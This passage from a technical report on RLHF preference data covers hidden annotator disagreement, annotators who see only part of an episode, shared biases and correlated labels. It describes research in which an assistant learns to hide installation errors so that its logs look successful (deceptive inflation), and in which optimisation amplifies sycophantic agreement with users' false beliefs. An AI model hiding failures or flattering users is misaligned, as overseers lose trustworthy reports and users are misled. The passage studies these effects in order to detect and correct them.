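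times what the method achieves, even with unlimited users. At τ = 5 this ratio is 2.5 (own calculation). Ordinary reward-model training can do worse. Its worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to τ, and exponentially once a KL limit applies. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no allowed rival beats, keeps the ratio close to τ/2 in both settings. These are worst cases, and typical populations may lose much less.

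Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a way to detect hidden differences. They train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the response itself explains. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. One version of their model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two together. The corresponding values for another version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other, r² is useful only for comparing datasets with the same kind of model.

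They also tested how often the reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

| Training labels and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, low end of the predicted distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

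Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution roughly halved the rate of harmful choices and slightly reduced accuracy. This is useful for safety, but it would also penalise responses that help some people a lot and do little for others.

Recording who gave each label helps because two labels from the same person provide some evidence of how much people differ, which anonymous labels do not. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO approximately. If every type of user labels every pair, they can learn the best policy exactly, but only by discarding the pairs on which the types disagree. They proved that no method that trains the policy directly can use the discarded pairs and still be exact. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this problem but takes more resources. Liu and colleagues, in their statistical survey of RLHF, add that the developer must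 first decide whether to aim for the average, a subgroup, each individual or some compromise.

### Annotators who cannot see everything

Annotators may share a goal and choose carefully but still reward the wrong behaviour because they see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while a person judges its work from the log alone. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log shows nothing about the installation, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

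For this report, we chose to value a successful installation at 5, skipping it at 0, a failure with a visible error at −1 and a hidden failure at −3. If half of attempts succeed, attempting the installation with errors visible is worth 2 on average, and attempting it with errors hidden is worth 1. But if annotators believe that a silent log means a hidden failure with probability p, they value it at −3p, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.5 − 1.5p. This is more than 2 whenever p is below one third, so training then favours hiding errors, however many labels it uses.

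Lang and colleagues proved a result for cases where what the person sees depends only on what happened. With unlimited labels, standard training favours policies that look best to the person. If such a policy isn't truly optimal, it must make people overestimate its results more than an optimal policy would, or sacrifice true reward so that people underestimate its results less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. For example, it is overjustification to print long logs that the user doesn't want, just to prove that an installation worked.

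Modelling what annotators see can help, but it doesn't always remove the error. In the example above with p = 0.1, the labels determine only that a silent log is worth −0.3 on average. That fits a value of −3 for hidden failures and 0 for skipping, but it also fits 0 for hidden failures and −1/3 for skipping, and the second pair makes hiding errors the best policy (own calculation). Lang and colleagues describe exactly which ambiguities remain with unlimited labels. They also prove that when none remain, small errors in the annotators' assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the annotator's limited view into account found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

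More labels from the same limited view won't reveal the problem, since the annotators may all agree. A developer can instead show annotators the full record, including hidden errors, tool outputs and sources, for a random sample of the pairs. The correction formula for automatic judges then applies, with the limited-view labels in place of the judge's scores. Annotators need extra time to examine the full record, and for complex tasks even that may not be enough.

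### Biases that annotators share

A bias that all annotators share can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose a correct answer deserves a reward 0.5 higher than one that agrees with the user's mistake, but annotators add 0.7 to any answer that agrees with the user. They then prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and the learned reward is 0.2 higher for that answer (own calculations). Held-out accuracy and agreement between annotators don't reveal the bias, because the held-out labels contain it too.

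There is evidence of such biases in practice. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured the scores that reward models gave to agreeing and correcting responses. The scores often differed, and optimisation changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration tested.

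They also derived how optimisation amplifies the bias. Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. Optimising at inverse temperature β changes the average of g by

Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is under the base policy. If 20% of base-policy responses agree with the user and they all score 0.2 higher than the rest, the share rises to 23% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 10 (own calculations).

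A test at one strength of optimisation may not predict the effect at another. Suppose correct answers all score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 2. Optimisation then makes agreement rarer than under the base policy when β is below about 4.6, and more common when β is higher (own calculation). Shapira and colleagues suggest that effectively no amplification occurs when the base policy is confident and almost never agrees with false beliefs. This holds for mild optimisation, but strong optimisation can make even very rare responses common, as in the earlier examples.

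Finding a bias that annotators share requires comparisons whose right answer is known independently. To test for a bias toward longer answers, a developer can pad one of two otherwise identical answers. Unbiased annotators would split evenly, while a bonus of 0.7 for length would make them choose the longer answer 67% of the time, a difference the developer could detect with about 70 labels (own calculations). To test for a bias toward answers that agree with the user, the developer can keep the same pair of answers and change only the view the user expresses in the prompt.

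Once the developer has identified the bias, a correction to the score can offset it. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest change to the optimised policy that stops agreement from rising above the base policy's level, which amounts to a penalty on agreeing responses. For a single prompt, the penalty is

(1/β) × log(M₁/M₀),

where M₁ and M₀ are the base policy's averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and other responses (own derivation). In the example with a constant gap of 0.2, the penalty is exactly 0.2. It doesn't reduce agreement below the base policy's level. The developer also has to identify prompts that contain false beliefs, because otherwise the penalty would discourage agreement with users who are right.

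### Labels that are not independent

Dependent labels usually slow learning without changing what a reward model learns in the long run. If each annotator gives m labels and the correlation between two labels from the same person is ρ, then n labels are about as informative as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The number of annotators can also set a hard limit. With K annotators, the expression approaches K/ρ as each of them gives more labels. For 65 annotators and ρ = 0.05, it never exceeds 1,300, so even unlimited labels would not reliably detect a fall of less than about 3.9 points in the win rate. Detecting a 2-point fall would take at least 245 annotators (own calculations). This limit applies when the developer wants to know what people in general prefer. It disappears if only the opinions of those 65 people matter.

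Gölz and colleagues account for this in their theory by counting users instead of labels. Each user can give several comparisons, correlated in any way, but only new users count as independent evidence. Labels on the same prompt, or on pairs that share responses, can be similarly correlated.

The spread of win rates between annotators can show whether labels from the same person are correlated. If 65 people each give 12 independent labels, their individual win rates should have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points from chance alone. A correlation of 0.05 raises this to 18 points, a large enough difference to detect with 65 people (own calculations). A developer can then calculate error bars by resampling whole annotators instead of single labels. A new study can reduce the problem by dividing the labels among more people. With the same correlation, 800 labels are equivalent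 to about 760 independent ones if 400 people give two each, compared with 510 if 65 people provide them all (own calculation).
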